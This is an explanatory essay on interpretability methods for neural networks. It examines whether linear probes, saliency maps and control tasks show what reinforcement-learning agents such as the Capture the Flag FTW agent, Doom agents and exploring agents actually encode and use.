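All three probes look equally good on the real task alone. The control task shows that the largest probe could do almost as well with random tags, so its accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. The defenders are therefore right that linear probes have less capacity to find patterns of their own. Linear probes still have some of that capacity, since the one tested here learned 71% of the random tags.

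Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise their tags. A comparison of two game agents could reverse in the same way if one encodes its surroundings in more detail.

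Other researchers accept the need for a control but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is simply to memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that seemed highly selective by other measures still scored 74% on random tags. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe, since a network that encodes each word's identity already provides most of what the probe needs.

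*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects how hard the concept is to extract as well as the probe's final accuracy.

Control tasks need some adaptation for games. A control task works only if the probe can memorise something that appears in both the training and test data, as words do in language. If a researcher gave every game frame its own random label, any probe would score about 50% on new games, so the control would not measure memorisation. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a shuffled control of roughly this kind for probes that decode positions and velocities in simulated environments. This gives a useful baseline, but a probe could beat it by recognising familiar places.

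In a game with fixed rooms, a room would be a better equivalent of a word. A researcher could give each room a random yes-or-no label and train a second probe to predict it. If the probe for "a monster is near" had an AUROC of 90% and the probe for random room labels had 85%, much of the first result could come from the probe memorizing which rooms usually contain monsters.

Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the policy uses the information. In the two-agent example, the probe for f does not rely on memorisation, but it still scores 100% on agent A.

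### When one concept stands in for another

Facts about a game tend to change together. An agent near an enemy is often losing health, and an agent carrying the flag is often heading home. A probe trained to detect one fact may therefore be detecting another.

A probe can achieve a high AUROC for a concept even if the hidden state records only something correlated with it. For example, an agent's hidden state might record only whether it has just lost health. Suppose this is true 90% of the time when an enemy is near and 10% of the time when no enemy is near. The best probe for "an enemy is near" then gives a higher score whenever the agent has just lost health. For a random pair of moments, one with an enemy near and one without, the probe ranks them correctly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and gives them equal scores 18% of the time. Counting ties as half correct gives an AUROC of 90%, although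 the hidden state contains no information about enemies beyond what the loss of health implies.

Correlated concepts also make it hard to tell from an agent's play which concepts its policy relies on. In the two-agent example, suppose the agents held the flag exactly when the route bent left, so that f and c were always equal. Only the first and last rows of the table would occur. Agent A would turn left 88% of the time with the flag and 50% without it, so it would appear to respond to the flag even though its logit doesn't include f. A similar correlation could also explain the match between the FTW agent's decoded concepts and its behaviour.

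One remedy is to test the probe only on moments where the rival concept has the same value. The imaginary agent's enemy probe gives the same score to every moment when the agent has just lost health, so its AUROC on those moments falls to 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls based on this idea. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

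The paper tests this possibility with two controls. The first gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this second control, by an average of 28 percentage points of AUROC in one model and 26 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

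Controls can thus support a probing result as well as undermine it. But each control tests only the alternative explanations that researchers have identified. Ravichander and colleagues suspect that probing cannot determine which of several correlated properties a network encodes, or how many such properties there are. Capture the Flag has several obvious candidates for these correlated properties, including the status display.

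### Knowledge that is not in use

The defenders can also argue that knowledge doesn't have to affect action at every moment. Someone who knows where the fire exit is will walk past it on most days. Similarly, an agent might keep track of the flags throughout a game but act on that information only occasionally.

This is a good objection to careless tests of reliance. Suppose agent B's logit were 2c − 3fk, with k = 1 only when an opponent is in view and k = 0 otherwise. Changing f would usually have no effect. A researcher who tested the agent only in empty corridors would wrongly conclude that it does not rely on the concept.

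The objection is weaker for agent A, whose actions don't depend on f in any situation. Agent A knows whether it has the flag by the definition that Jaderberg and colleagues use, but not by one that requires knowledge to be able to guide action. Both sides would agree about every number in the table, so they disagree about agent A only over the meaning of "know".

Real networks can contain information that they fail to use correctly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested six language models on tracking a variable's value through a Python program. When the models gave the wrong value, probes still recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the chance rate. The recovered value was often the model's second-ranked answer, so in those cases the information probably influenced the output, but not enough to determine the answer. This result is closer to the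 defenders' idea of unused knowledge than to agent A.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent agents to steer a simple machine towards a rewarded state that they could not observe directly. An agent can fail at this because it does not encode the machine's state, or because it encodes the state but still chooses badly. Allchin calls the second failure a "planning gap". Unlike reward alone, a probe can distinguish these failures. But another test is needed to tell whether an agent with a planning gap is using the state badly or ignoring it.

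### Measuring decoding and use in the same network

Some recent studies have measured both decodability and causal effect. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025), a vision network counts the shapes in an image. The network has one vector for each image patch and a summary vector that it uses for the final answer. The researchers trained linear probes to decode the count from these vectors at each layer. They also copied vectors from one image into the network's processing of another with a different count, to see whether the answer changed.

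Probe accuracy often did not match the effect of replacing vectors. In the final layers, probes could decode the count from patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from the same patches, yet replacing their vectors could change the answer. Probes on the summary vector reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but that vector affected the answer only in the final layers.

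Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the final patches have an accurate count but no longer pass it on to the summary vector. They tested only one network and used 20 pairs of images for the replacements. The result also applies imperfectly to recurrent game agents, because their hidden states feed into the next step, so information that an agent does not use now may still affect a later action.

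*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a related mismatch in a model that handles both images and text. A probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but changing the sixth layer had a larger effect than changing any other single layer.

A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to which parts of the hidden state affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model. They broke the model's hidden state into 16,384 components and ranked them twice, by their contribution to the probe's weights and by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's true-or-false answer. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing components that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for components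 important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

The gap was smaller when the researchers chose components using half the data and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% for the shared components and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only components therefore had some effect. For game agents, this suggests that the hidden-state values with the largest weights in a probe are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the policy.

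There is also direct evidence from a game agent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) probed a recurrent agent trained on a box-pushing puzzle. One probe predicted which box the agent would move next, and another predicted which way each box would go. Both did well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 74 and 86 out of 100. But editing the agent's hidden state with these probes changed its actions as intended in only 5.5% of cases for the first probe and 49% for the second.

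### Probes as a source of hypotheses

The agent in the box-pushing puzzle also illustrates a middle view, in which a successful probe suggests a hypothesis about what the policy uses and researchers then test it by other means. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe for box directions to find a part of the hidden state that influences the agent's plan. Without the probe, they would have had to search a much larger space of possible edits.

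The middle view requires a more specific prediction than "the agent knows about the flag". Here, the prediction would be that setting f to 0 on a route that bends left makes agent B more likely to turn left but doesn't change what agent A does. A good hypothesis also specifies when the concept should matter, so that researchers don't test it only when even an agent that relies on it would have no reason to respond.

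Some evidence suggests that probes are good guides to the features a model uses. In the truthfulness study, even the components that mattered only to the probe changed about six times as many answers as random ones. Choosing components by how active they were, as well as by their weight in the probe, raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. *Probing Classifiers* describes interventions on language models that led to opposite conclusions about whether the models used the features that probes had found, as one would expect if probes often, but not always, find features that a model uses.

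Probes can also miss information that a policy uses. They cover only the concepts a researcher thought to test, and an agent may organise the game in a way that matches none of them. Middle-layer patches in the counting network could change its answer, but ranking them by probe accuracy would have made them look unpromising. A list of well-decoded concepts is a reasonable place to start looking for what a policy uses, but it may leave out some of the most important parts.

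## What else could explain the Capture the Flag results

Probes recover facts about the flags, the bases and the teammate from the FTW agent's hidden state. The agent had easier sources for some of these facts than watching the game and remembering what it saw, because its screen shows flag status and its reward changes when certain flag events happen. An architecture can also make some concepts decodable before any training, and a rare concept can make a single unit look more selective than it is. The preprint's supplement contains most of the information needed to check these possibilities, although Jaderberg and colleagues do not present them as rival explanations.

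### Flag status on the screen

Jaderberg and colleagues state that the agent's policy uses the same interface as human players, but they don't describe the symbols in the status display. Suppose each flag has one symbol with three forms, for "at base", "carried" and "dropped". Three of the best-known concepts would then follow from the display:

- An opponent holds the agent's flag whenever that flag's symbol shows "carried", since only opponents can carry it.
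- Both flags are stray whenever both symbols show "dropped".
- The teammate holds the opposing flag whenever its symbol shows "carried" and the agent isn't carrying it. In teams of two, nobody else could be.

A linear probe can make these combinations. Let a be 1 when the opposing flag's symbol shows "carried" and m be 1 when the agent itself has the flag. Then a − m is 1 when the teammate has the flag and 0 otherwise. A hidden state that only copied the symbols and recorded whether the agent was carrying a flag could therefore give the probe an AUROC of 100% on all three concepts, without any memory of earlier play or reasoning about events behind walls.

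The researchers removed a different shortcut by rotating each indoor map at random, so that agents could not navigate by the sky. Keeping the display made sense for a comparison with humans, who also use it, but it means we don't know where the agents' flag information comes from.

The network still has to learn to read the display, starting with no information about which of its 7,056 pixels matter. A person who sees in the corner of the screen that the flag is gone knows that it is gone. The display therefore weakens the evidence for memory and inference more than the evidence for knowledge.

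The scores also suggest that the agents did not simply copy the symbols on the display. If the display marks dropped flags, accurate copying would give an AUROC near 100% for "both flags are stray", but the FTW agent reached 91% and the self-play agent 70%. Both agents played with the display, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference between them, though the FTW agent may have learned to read it better.

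### What the saliency maps add

The supplement presents its gradient analysis as saliency maps of the current frame. For some output f of the network, the saliency of the pixel at row i and column j is

‖∂f<sub>t</sub> / ∂x<sub>t,ij</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>.

The derivative measures how fast f changes as the pixel's colour values change slightly, and the bars mean the absolute values are added up.

Jaderberg and colleagues report that the value estimate was sensitive to the flag, to other players and to parts of the on-screen information. In a short sequence they show, the unit that tracks whether an opponent is holding a flag was at first most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag, and two steps later to both opponents. Two steps after that, the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, and the unit was most sensitive to the on-screen information.

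This is good evidence that the display influences the unit. It also suggests that the display isn't the unit's only source of information, because the unit was sensitive to the carrier while the carrier was in view. But the researchers selected this single situation, so it doesn't show how often the unit depends on each source.

Gradients can also miss a strong dependence. Suppose a unit's value is f = sigmoid(20(x − 0.5)), where x is the brightness of one display pixel, 0 when the flag is at base and 1 when it is away. The unit depends only on x, and its value rises from almost 0 to almost 1 when x changes from 0 to 1. But the gradient is only about 0.0009 at either end, compared with 5 at the midpoint, so the pixel would look unimportant on a gradient map whether the flag was at base or away.

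These maps also cover only the current frame. If the agent saw a symbol change two seconds ago and stored that information, the map may not highlight anything. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, notes this limitation of saliency maps in general. It also describes a case where they exposed a shortcut much like the one suspected here. An agent performed well, but the maps showed that it based its decisions on an added hint correlated with the best action.

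*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested hypotheses drawn from three types of saliency map for Atari agents. It concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining, because the explanations people draw from them are often subjective and unfalsifiable. The map for the opponent unit suggests a hypothesis, which one could test by changing the symbol and recording how the unit responds.

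A saliency map of the screen also can't show how the agent uses inputs that are not pixels. For example, when the flag returned to its base, the symbol changed, but the agent may also have received a reward.

### A reward that depends on the flags

At every step, the FTW agent's fast LSTM receives the processed picture, the previous action and the previous reward, along with signals from the rest of its memory. The reward depends on 13 game events. The table gives the sign of each event's starting weight for the FTW agents, and the fixed weight that the self-play baseline used:

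| Event | FTW starting sign | Self-play weight |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent tags me while I have the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags me while I don't | − | 0 |
| I capture the flag | + | 6 |
| I pick up the flag | + | 1 |
| I return the flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| My teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| I tag an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
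| I tag an opponent who doesn't | + | 1 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return the flag | − | 0 |

An LSTM could turn these brief rewards into a lasting record. Each of its memory cells updates by

c<sub>t</sub> = f·c<sub>t−1</sub> + i·g,

where f sets how much of the old value to keep, i sets how much of a new value to admit, and g is the new value. Suppose the agent's reward is 0.7 when its teammate picks up the flag and 1.5 when its teammate captures it. Suppose also that training has produced a cell with i = sigmoid(40(r − 0.35)), f = 1 − i and g = tanh(10(1.1 − r)), where r is the previous reward and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With these invented numbers, the cell behaves as follows:

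| What has just happened | r | i | g | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | stays at 0 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | becomes 1 |
| Nothing for ten seconds | 0 | 0 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | becomes −1 |

The cell switches on at one reward value, holds its state while nothing happens, and switches off at another. It tracks "my teammate holds the flag" without using any pixels. Other events in the real game also produce rewards, perhaps sometimes of similar size, so the network would probably need further cues to tell them apart.

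If the teammate unit worked only from rewards, it would stay on after an opponent tagged the teammate and the flag dropped, because none of the 13 events covers this. It would stay on until some later event reset it. The recordings that Jaderberg and colleagues already had would be enough to check for this mistake. If the unit switches off promptly when the flag drops, it must be using the picture as well.

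According to the supplement, the agents "did not have direct access to these events". This is compatible with the network receiving reward as an input, because the reward is a single number with no label for the event that produced it, and two events with the same weight give the same number. But the number still carries information about the event, especially when the weights differ.

Each agent's starting reward weights were +ε or −ε, with ε drawn at random between 0.1 and 10. The supplement's notation doesn't make clear whether an agent drew ε once or separately for each weight, which affects how much information the reward carried early in training. If an agent drew ε only once, all favourable events initially produced the same reward, and random changes to individual weights then made their rewards differ. The reward would have become more informative about the flags as training went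 on. This might be one reason why the single teammate unit appeared late, but nobody has tested this.

### Why the self-play comparison is not clean

The self-play agent is the study's main comparison, and it had much less help from its reward. According to the supplement, it is an LSTM agent trained with the losses of UNREAL, an earlier DeepMind agent, and all the agents in the study share the same high-level architecture. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), which introduced UNREAL, describes it as receiving its last action and reward along with the picture. The self-play agent therefore very probably receives its previous reward too.

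Even so, the baseline would not be able to tell from the input that a teammate or an opponent had picked up a flag. Both events have a reward weight of zero for the baseline, so its reward is the same as when nothing happens. The FTW agents' weights started at non-zero values and changed by 20% at a time, so they could never reach exactly zero.

The published labels for the FTW agent's selective units fit this difference well. Each labelled condition begins with an event that changes the FTW agent's reward but not the baseline's: the teammate picking up a flag, an opponent picking up a flag, or an opponent tagging the agent. This may partly explain why the researchers found four selective units in the FTW agent and two in the baseline. This explanation is an inference from the list of events, and Jaderberg and colleagues do not discuss it.

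The rewards also affect which visual features the network learns. Both agents trained with UNREAL's auxiliary reward-prediction loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* explains that this loss serves only to shape the agent's visual features. Half of its training examples end in a non-zero reward, so even rare rewarding events have a large influence. For the FTW agent, but not the baseline, these events include pick-ups by the opponents, which should train its convolutional layers to register anything on screen that makes such a pick-up more likely.

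The reward explanation applies less well to the headline result, "both flags are stray". A flag can become stray when the agent or its teammate tags an opponent who has it, or when an opponent tags the agent or its teammate while they have it. Of these four cases, the 13 events cover only the two that involve the agent directly. The FTW agent receives a reward signal in both, and the baseline in one. Neither agent could track stray flags reliably from rewards alone, so most of the 21-percentage-point gap probably has another cause.

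A fairer comparison would use two other agents that the supplement defines. Both trained in a population, but one kept the fixed Quake rewards and the other had evolved rewards. Probing both would isolate the effect of the rewards. Comparing the second with the full FTW agent, which differs only in its two-speed memory, would isolate the effect of that memory. The published probe results cover only the self-play agent, the FTW agent at several stages of training, and an untrained FTW agent.

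### What an untrained network can encode

The study's randomly initialised FTW agent is a useful baseline for the 200 features because even random filters respond differently to a red room and a grey one. Probes could decode more knowledge from the agent as it trained, so the architecture cannot account for everything they find in the trained agent.

The gap between the trained and untrained agents' scores does not show what training added. The trained agent may have learned to work out where its teammate is, to copy a symbol from the corner of the screen, or to store a reward in a memory cell, and any of these would raise its score above the untrained agent's.

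The untrained agent is an especially weak baseline for questions about the past. If the gate that controls how much old memory to keep sits near 0.5, as it might in a random LSTM, any trace of an input roughly halves at each step, leaving about a millionth after 20 steps. A trained network that had only learned to hold information for a second would easily beat it, whatever the information was and wherever it came from.

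The games may also have differed between agents. An untrained agent moves at random and rarely carries a flag, so recordings of its own play would contain few of the situations that matter in Capture the Flag. The supplement does not specify whether the researchers probed each agent on its own games or all of them on a shared set. It would be cleaner to feed the same recorded frames, actions and rewards through each network and compare the hidden states.

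### Rare concepts and the 97% rule

Whether it is impressive for a unit to pass the study's 97% accuracy test depends on how often the concept is true. If it is true at a share p of moments,

accuracy = p × (share of true cases caught) + (1 − p) × (share of false cases correctly rejected).

If a concept is true only 2% of the time, always answering "no" passes the test. If it is true 10% of the time, always answering "no" scores only 90%, but a unit that misses a fifth of the true cases and errs on 1% of the false ones still passes, with 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 97.1%.

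| Hypothetical predictor | Concept true | True cases caught | False cases rejected | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 2% | 0% | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| Imperfect unit | 10% | 80% | 99% | 97.1% | 89.5% |

The results in the AUROC column look much worse because AUROC does not depend on how common the true cases are. For a predictor that outputs only yes or no, AUROC equals the average of the two middle columns.

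Balanced training similarly protects the probe scores from the base-rate problem. When a concept is true 2% of the time, this training gives each true case 49 times the weight of a false one. The problem still applies to the selective units.

Class imbalance probably matters less for the teammate unit than the first row suggests. Pairs of FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than the pairs of humans they played. If a teammate made half of 16 captures and took five seconds to carry each flag home, it would hold the flag for 40 of the 300 seconds, or 13% of the game. Always answering "no" would then score 87%, and the imperfect unit in the second row would score 96.5%, just missing the threshold. The carrying time is a guess, and the recordings used to find the units came from games against scripted bots, where teammates may hold the flag more or less often.

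Jaderberg and colleagues also plot the activity of selected units separately for different game situations. These plots are more informative than the accuracy figure because how often a situation occurs does not affect the shape of the activity distribution within it. Reporting the share of true cases caught alongside the accuracy would show whether the accuracy is high mainly because the situation is rare.

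### Which concepts are hardest to explain away

The concepts differ a good deal in how easily the display or the reward could supply them. The following classification is an inference from the rules, the list of events and the assumed three-form display:

| Concept | Could the display supply it? | Could the reward supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent holds my flag | Yes | Mostly, but not if my teammate tags the carrier |
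| My teammate holds the flag | Yes, by elimination | Mostly, but not when the flag drops |
| Both flags are stray | Yes | Only in part |
| I saw my teammate recently | No | No |
| I will be in the opponents' base soon | No | No |

A probe can answer many questions about the past even if the agent has no memory, because flag status changes slowly compared with the time spans in the study. Suppose a flag is stray for 75 consecutive steps (five seconds) in every 750, and an agent with no memory encodes only whether it is stray now. A probe then tries to decode whether the flag was stray 20 steps ago. The correct answer is yes at 75 steps, and the flag is still stray at 55 of them (73%). The correct answer is no at the other 675 steps, and the flag is not stray now at 655 of them (97%). The AUROC is the average of these two percentages, 85%.

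An agent that only reads the current display could therefore do well on this question about the past. If the study's "20 frames" are frames of the game engine, they cover only five of the agent's steps, and the same calculation gives an AUROC of 96%. The same argument applies to predicting whether the flag will be stray 20 steps from now. A more demanding test would use only moments when the flag's status had changed within the interval, because the current symbol then gives the wrong answer.

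"Did I see my teammate recently?" is a better test of memory, because the flag symbols do not show whether the teammate has been in view and none of the 13 events depends on it. A strict test would leave out the easy cases, where the teammate is still visible. If a probe still succeeded after the teammate had disappeared behind a wall, the hidden state would have to contain some trace of the earlier sighting. Probing for where an unseen teammate is now would be a harder test, since the agent would have to update its information without seeing the teammate move.

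It also helps to test a probe before the agent has had a chance to learn the answer. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post about a recurrent agent that plays with a partner, describes probes that predict which of three corridors the partner is heading towards. The probe's F1 score was 0.344 at the start of the episode, no better than chance, and rose to 0.903 by step five. The low starting score makes it unlikely that the later success came from something fixed in the setup.

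"Will I be in the opponents' base soon?" is an intermediate case. The answer cannot be read directly from the display or the reward, but it often can be from the current picture, so the most useful cases would be those where the base is still out of sight.

### Controls that would separate the sources

Researchers could settle much of this by changing the agent's inputs while keeping the network fixed. There is a precedent in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), which investigates what drives agents' behaviour by manipulating simple grid worlds. For Capture the Flag, one could replay recorded games through the FTW network with the display hidden, with the reward input set to zero, or with both changes, and apply the existing probe each time. The results for "my teammate holds the flag" should depend on where the information comes from:

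| Source of the information | Display hidden | Reward zeroed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only | Score falls | No change | Score falls |
| Reward only | No change | Score falls | Score falls |
| Either one is enough | No change | No change | Score falls |
| The rest of the picture, and memory of it | No change | No change | No change |

The combined condition matters because the network might use the display and the reward as backups for each other. Removing either one alone would then have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither was important.

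Setting the reward to zero is a fairly gentle change, since the agent receives no reward at most steps anyway. Hiding the display is harsher, because the network has never seen a game without it and the score might fall simply because the picture is unfamiliar. A better test would replace the true symbol with a false but familiar one, such as "at base" while the teammate is carrying the flag. If the probe's output changed to match the false symbol, the information in the hidden state would be coming from the display. Similarly, one could insert the reward for a teammate's pick-up when no pick-up had happened.

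Another control is to train a second probe on the output of the convolutional layers, before the LSTM. These layers process only the current frame and have no access to the reward. If this probe did as well as the one on the hidden state, there would be no reason to think the concept depends on the agent's memory. If it did worse, the difference might come from memory, or from the LSTM converting information in the current frame into a form that a linear probe can use. Resetting the LSTM's memory just before each test frame would distinguish these explanations, because the network could still process the current frame but would have no memory of earlier ones.

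## Whether agents that encode a concept better also play better

If a policy relies on a concept that matters for scoring, encoding that concept more clearly should usually help the agent play better. Comparing the FTW agent with the self-play agent supports this prediction, but only weakly, because the two differ in many other ways. Studies that compared encoding with skill in Doom, furnished 3D rooms, Atari games and a card game found conflicting results.

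### Training a Doom agent to detect enemies

One way to test the prediction is to train two agents, only one of them to encode a concept, and compare how well they play. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) makes this comparison in ViZDoom deathmatches, where the agent scores by killing computer-controlled opponents.

They started from the recurrent Q-learning design of Hausknecht and Stone. A Q-learning network estimates the total future reward that would follow from each possible action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. In this agent, convolutional layers process each frame and pass the result to an LSTM, which produces the estimates.

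The agent coped with simple levels where it only had to turn or attack, but in deathmatches it fired constantly, whether or not anything was in front of it. Penalizing it for using ammunition didn't solve the problem, because it kept firing when the penalty was small and never fired when the penalty was large.

An agent that cannot tell when an enemy is present would behave this way. Suppose a hit earns 1 point and an enemy is in view in a quarter of frames. A shot hits 40% of the time if an enemy is in view and never otherwise. An agent that cannot distinguish these frames can expect 10% of its shots to hit, so it scores best by always firing if the penalty per shot is below 0.1 points and never firing if it is above. An agent that recognises enemies could fire only when one is in view. With a penalty of 0.2 points, it would still gain 0.2 points per shot on average.

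Lample and Chaplot also suspected that their agent could not detect enemies accurately. They modified the game engine to report which kinds of object were visible in each frame, and used only the yes-or-no value for enemies. They added a second branch to the network, which predicts this value from the output of the convolutional layers. Training minimises a combination of the Q-learning loss and an auxiliary loss, the cross-entropy loss on this prediction (the loss used to fit a logistic-regression probe). Both losses adjust the convolutional layers. The engine's labels are available only during training, and in play the agent receives only pixels.

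On a single known map where the only weapon was a rocket launcher, the agent trained with the extra target reached a kill-to-death ratio above 4.0 after 65 hours. The best ratio without that target was below 2.0.

### Why the same information did not help as an input

Lample and Chaplot also tried having a separate network predict the game features and pass its predictions to the LSTM as an input. This agent did no better than the original. They concluded that the benefit depends on the two tasks sharing convolutional layers.

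If the original agent had lacked only the fact "an enemy is in view", the extra input should have helped, as long as the separate network was reasonably accurate. But this fact is a single bit, with the same value whether the enemy is at the left edge of the screen or in the centre. The agent needs to turn in the first case and fire in the second.

To predict that an enemy is present, the shared layers need filters that respond to enemies, and these filters respond most strongly where the enemy appears in the image. The LSTM therefore receives information about the enemy's position, although the training target does not include it.

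The benefit seems to arise in the agent's visual processing, before anything reaches its memory. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the policy uses visual information about enemies, but weaker evidence that it uses the specific concept the agent was trained to predict. Lample and Chaplot inferred from the original agent's firing that it detected enemies poorly, but the experiment didn't measure how well it encoded them. Linear probes on both agents' hidden states would have tested this directly.

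They also report that accuracy on the enemy-detection task correlates with the agent's final performance. Detection accuracy settled within a few hours, while training the agent took up to a week, so they used the accuracy to choose settings early. One setting was dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Detection accuracy settled at 90% with dropout and 70% without it, and the agent with dropout also played much better.

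However, dropout could have improved all of the agent's visual features, including those for walls, rockets and health packs. In that case, high detection accuracy may have reflected good vision in general, and the better play may have come from features unrelated to enemies.

In the complete agent, the detector also helps determine which of two networks chooses the action. If it detects an enemy and the agent has ammunition, a network trained for combat is used. Otherwise, a network trained to explore and gather items is used. The agent's actions therefore depend on the predicted concept by design. This switch does not explain the doubled kill-to-death ratio, because that comparison used only the combat network.

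Adding the exploration network brought a further gain, raising the ratio from 3.12 to 6.94 on three unfamiliar maps. But this change gave the agent both a second network with its own rewards and a reason to use the detector, so the result doesn't isolate the value of detecting enemies.

### Enemy information in later Doom agents

*Gunner* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) still uses Lample and Chaplot's branch for detecting enemies and items, but replaces the usual three convolutional layers with a 15-layer network. In 15-minute matches, an agent with the deeper network averaged 325 kills, compared with 274 for a recurrent agent with the shallower one.

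Sun and Zhang suggest that the deeper network is better at identifying enemies, and describe the improvement in collecting items as modest. But items collected rose from 73 to 87, or 19%, and kills also rose by 19%. These figures fit a general improvement in vision at least as well as an improvement specific to enemies.

ViZDoom can also supply much more detailed targets than a yes-or-no value. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* explains that the engine can label every pixel on the screen with the object it belongs to. These labels are perfect training data for segmentation models, which divide a picture into objects. A model trained on them has to learn an enemy's position and outline, as well as whether it is there.

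A network can locate enemies well without being able to play. In *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images*, Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues (2022) recorded frames while Lample and Chaplot's agent played Doom. They passed the frames through image networks that had never played a game, and used linear regression on the outputs to predict the nearest enemies' positions and sizes on the screen.

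The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had an average R² of 0.68. The best network trained on unlabelled Doom frames had 0.81.

The researchers left out frames without enemies, so their test covers locating enemies but not detecting whether any are present. Even so, if a network with no policy encodes enemy positions this well, an agent's high probe score for visible enemies is only weak evidence of skill.

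### What agents remember about a room

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale et al., 2020) compared agents that all learned the same task but encoded very different amounts of information about their surroundings. The agents explore an L-shaped room containing up to 20 objects, drawn from 50 kinds and 10 colours. An agent earns 1 point for each object it visits for the first time. Each time it has visited them all, the points become available again. Each episode lasts 900 steps. To explore well, an agent needs to remember where it has been, but it gets no reward for remembering the objects' colours.

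Each agent has a two-layer LSTM. Two of the agents also have a predictive loss, which trains them to anticipate future views. At some step t, a second LSTM starts from the agent's hidden state h<sub>t</sub> and receives the actions that the agent went on to take. It then produces a simulated state s<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup> for k steps ahead, up to a maximum of 16. The two losses use this simulated state differently:

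- **CPC|A** (action-conditional contrastive predictive coding) trains a classifier to tell whether a given frame encoding is the true one for step t + k or comes from another moment.
- **SimCore** trains a generative model to predict the pixels of the frame at step t + k.

Whether an agent is trained to classify frames or to predict pixels may affect what it stores. A classifier can often pick out the right frame from the position of the walls alone, but a network that predicts pixels also needs to encode that there is a red object around the corner.

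Das and colleagues trained another LSTM to answer questions from the agent's hidden states, to find out what those states contained. This decoder starts from the agent's hidden state, reads a question such as "What shape is the green object?", and outputs a one-word answer. Gradients from the decoder don't reach the agent, so training it leaves the agent unchanged. The researchers scored the answers at the last step of the episode, when the object might have been out of sight for a long time.

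The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The agent in the "questions only" column received blank images, so its score indicates how accurate guessing from the question alone can be. The agent in the last column did receive gradients from the question-answering task.

| Question | Questions only | Plain LSTM | CPC\|A | SimCore | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the [colour] object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
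| What colour is the [shape]? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a [shape]? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many [shape]s are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many [colour] objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| What is the [colour] object near the [shape]? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What colour is the [shape] near the [other shape]? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All types, including comparisons | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

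The SimCore agent did much better than the other two explorers on questions about colours, shapes and which objects were near each other. It was no better than CPC|A at counting objects of a given shape. None of the agents did much better than guessing on whether the room contained equal numbers of two kinds of object.

All the agents that could see the room explored it well, visiting every object more than once. Das and colleagues report that the CPC|A and SimCore agents earned the most reward in the experiment with shape questions. The CPC|A agent therefore explored better than the plain LSTM agent, but the decoder rarely named the right shape for either (6% and 4% of the time). It named the right shape 72% of the time for the SimCore agent, which is also predictive and also explored well.

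The plain agent's low scores seem to come from its training, which did little to encourage storing shapes, rather than from the decoder. Giving the decoder more processing steps, up to 12, improved its answers for the SimCore agent but never raised them above chance for the plain agent. An agent of the same type trained on the answers reached 96% on shapes, so the questions weren't too hard and the plain agent could have stored shapes.

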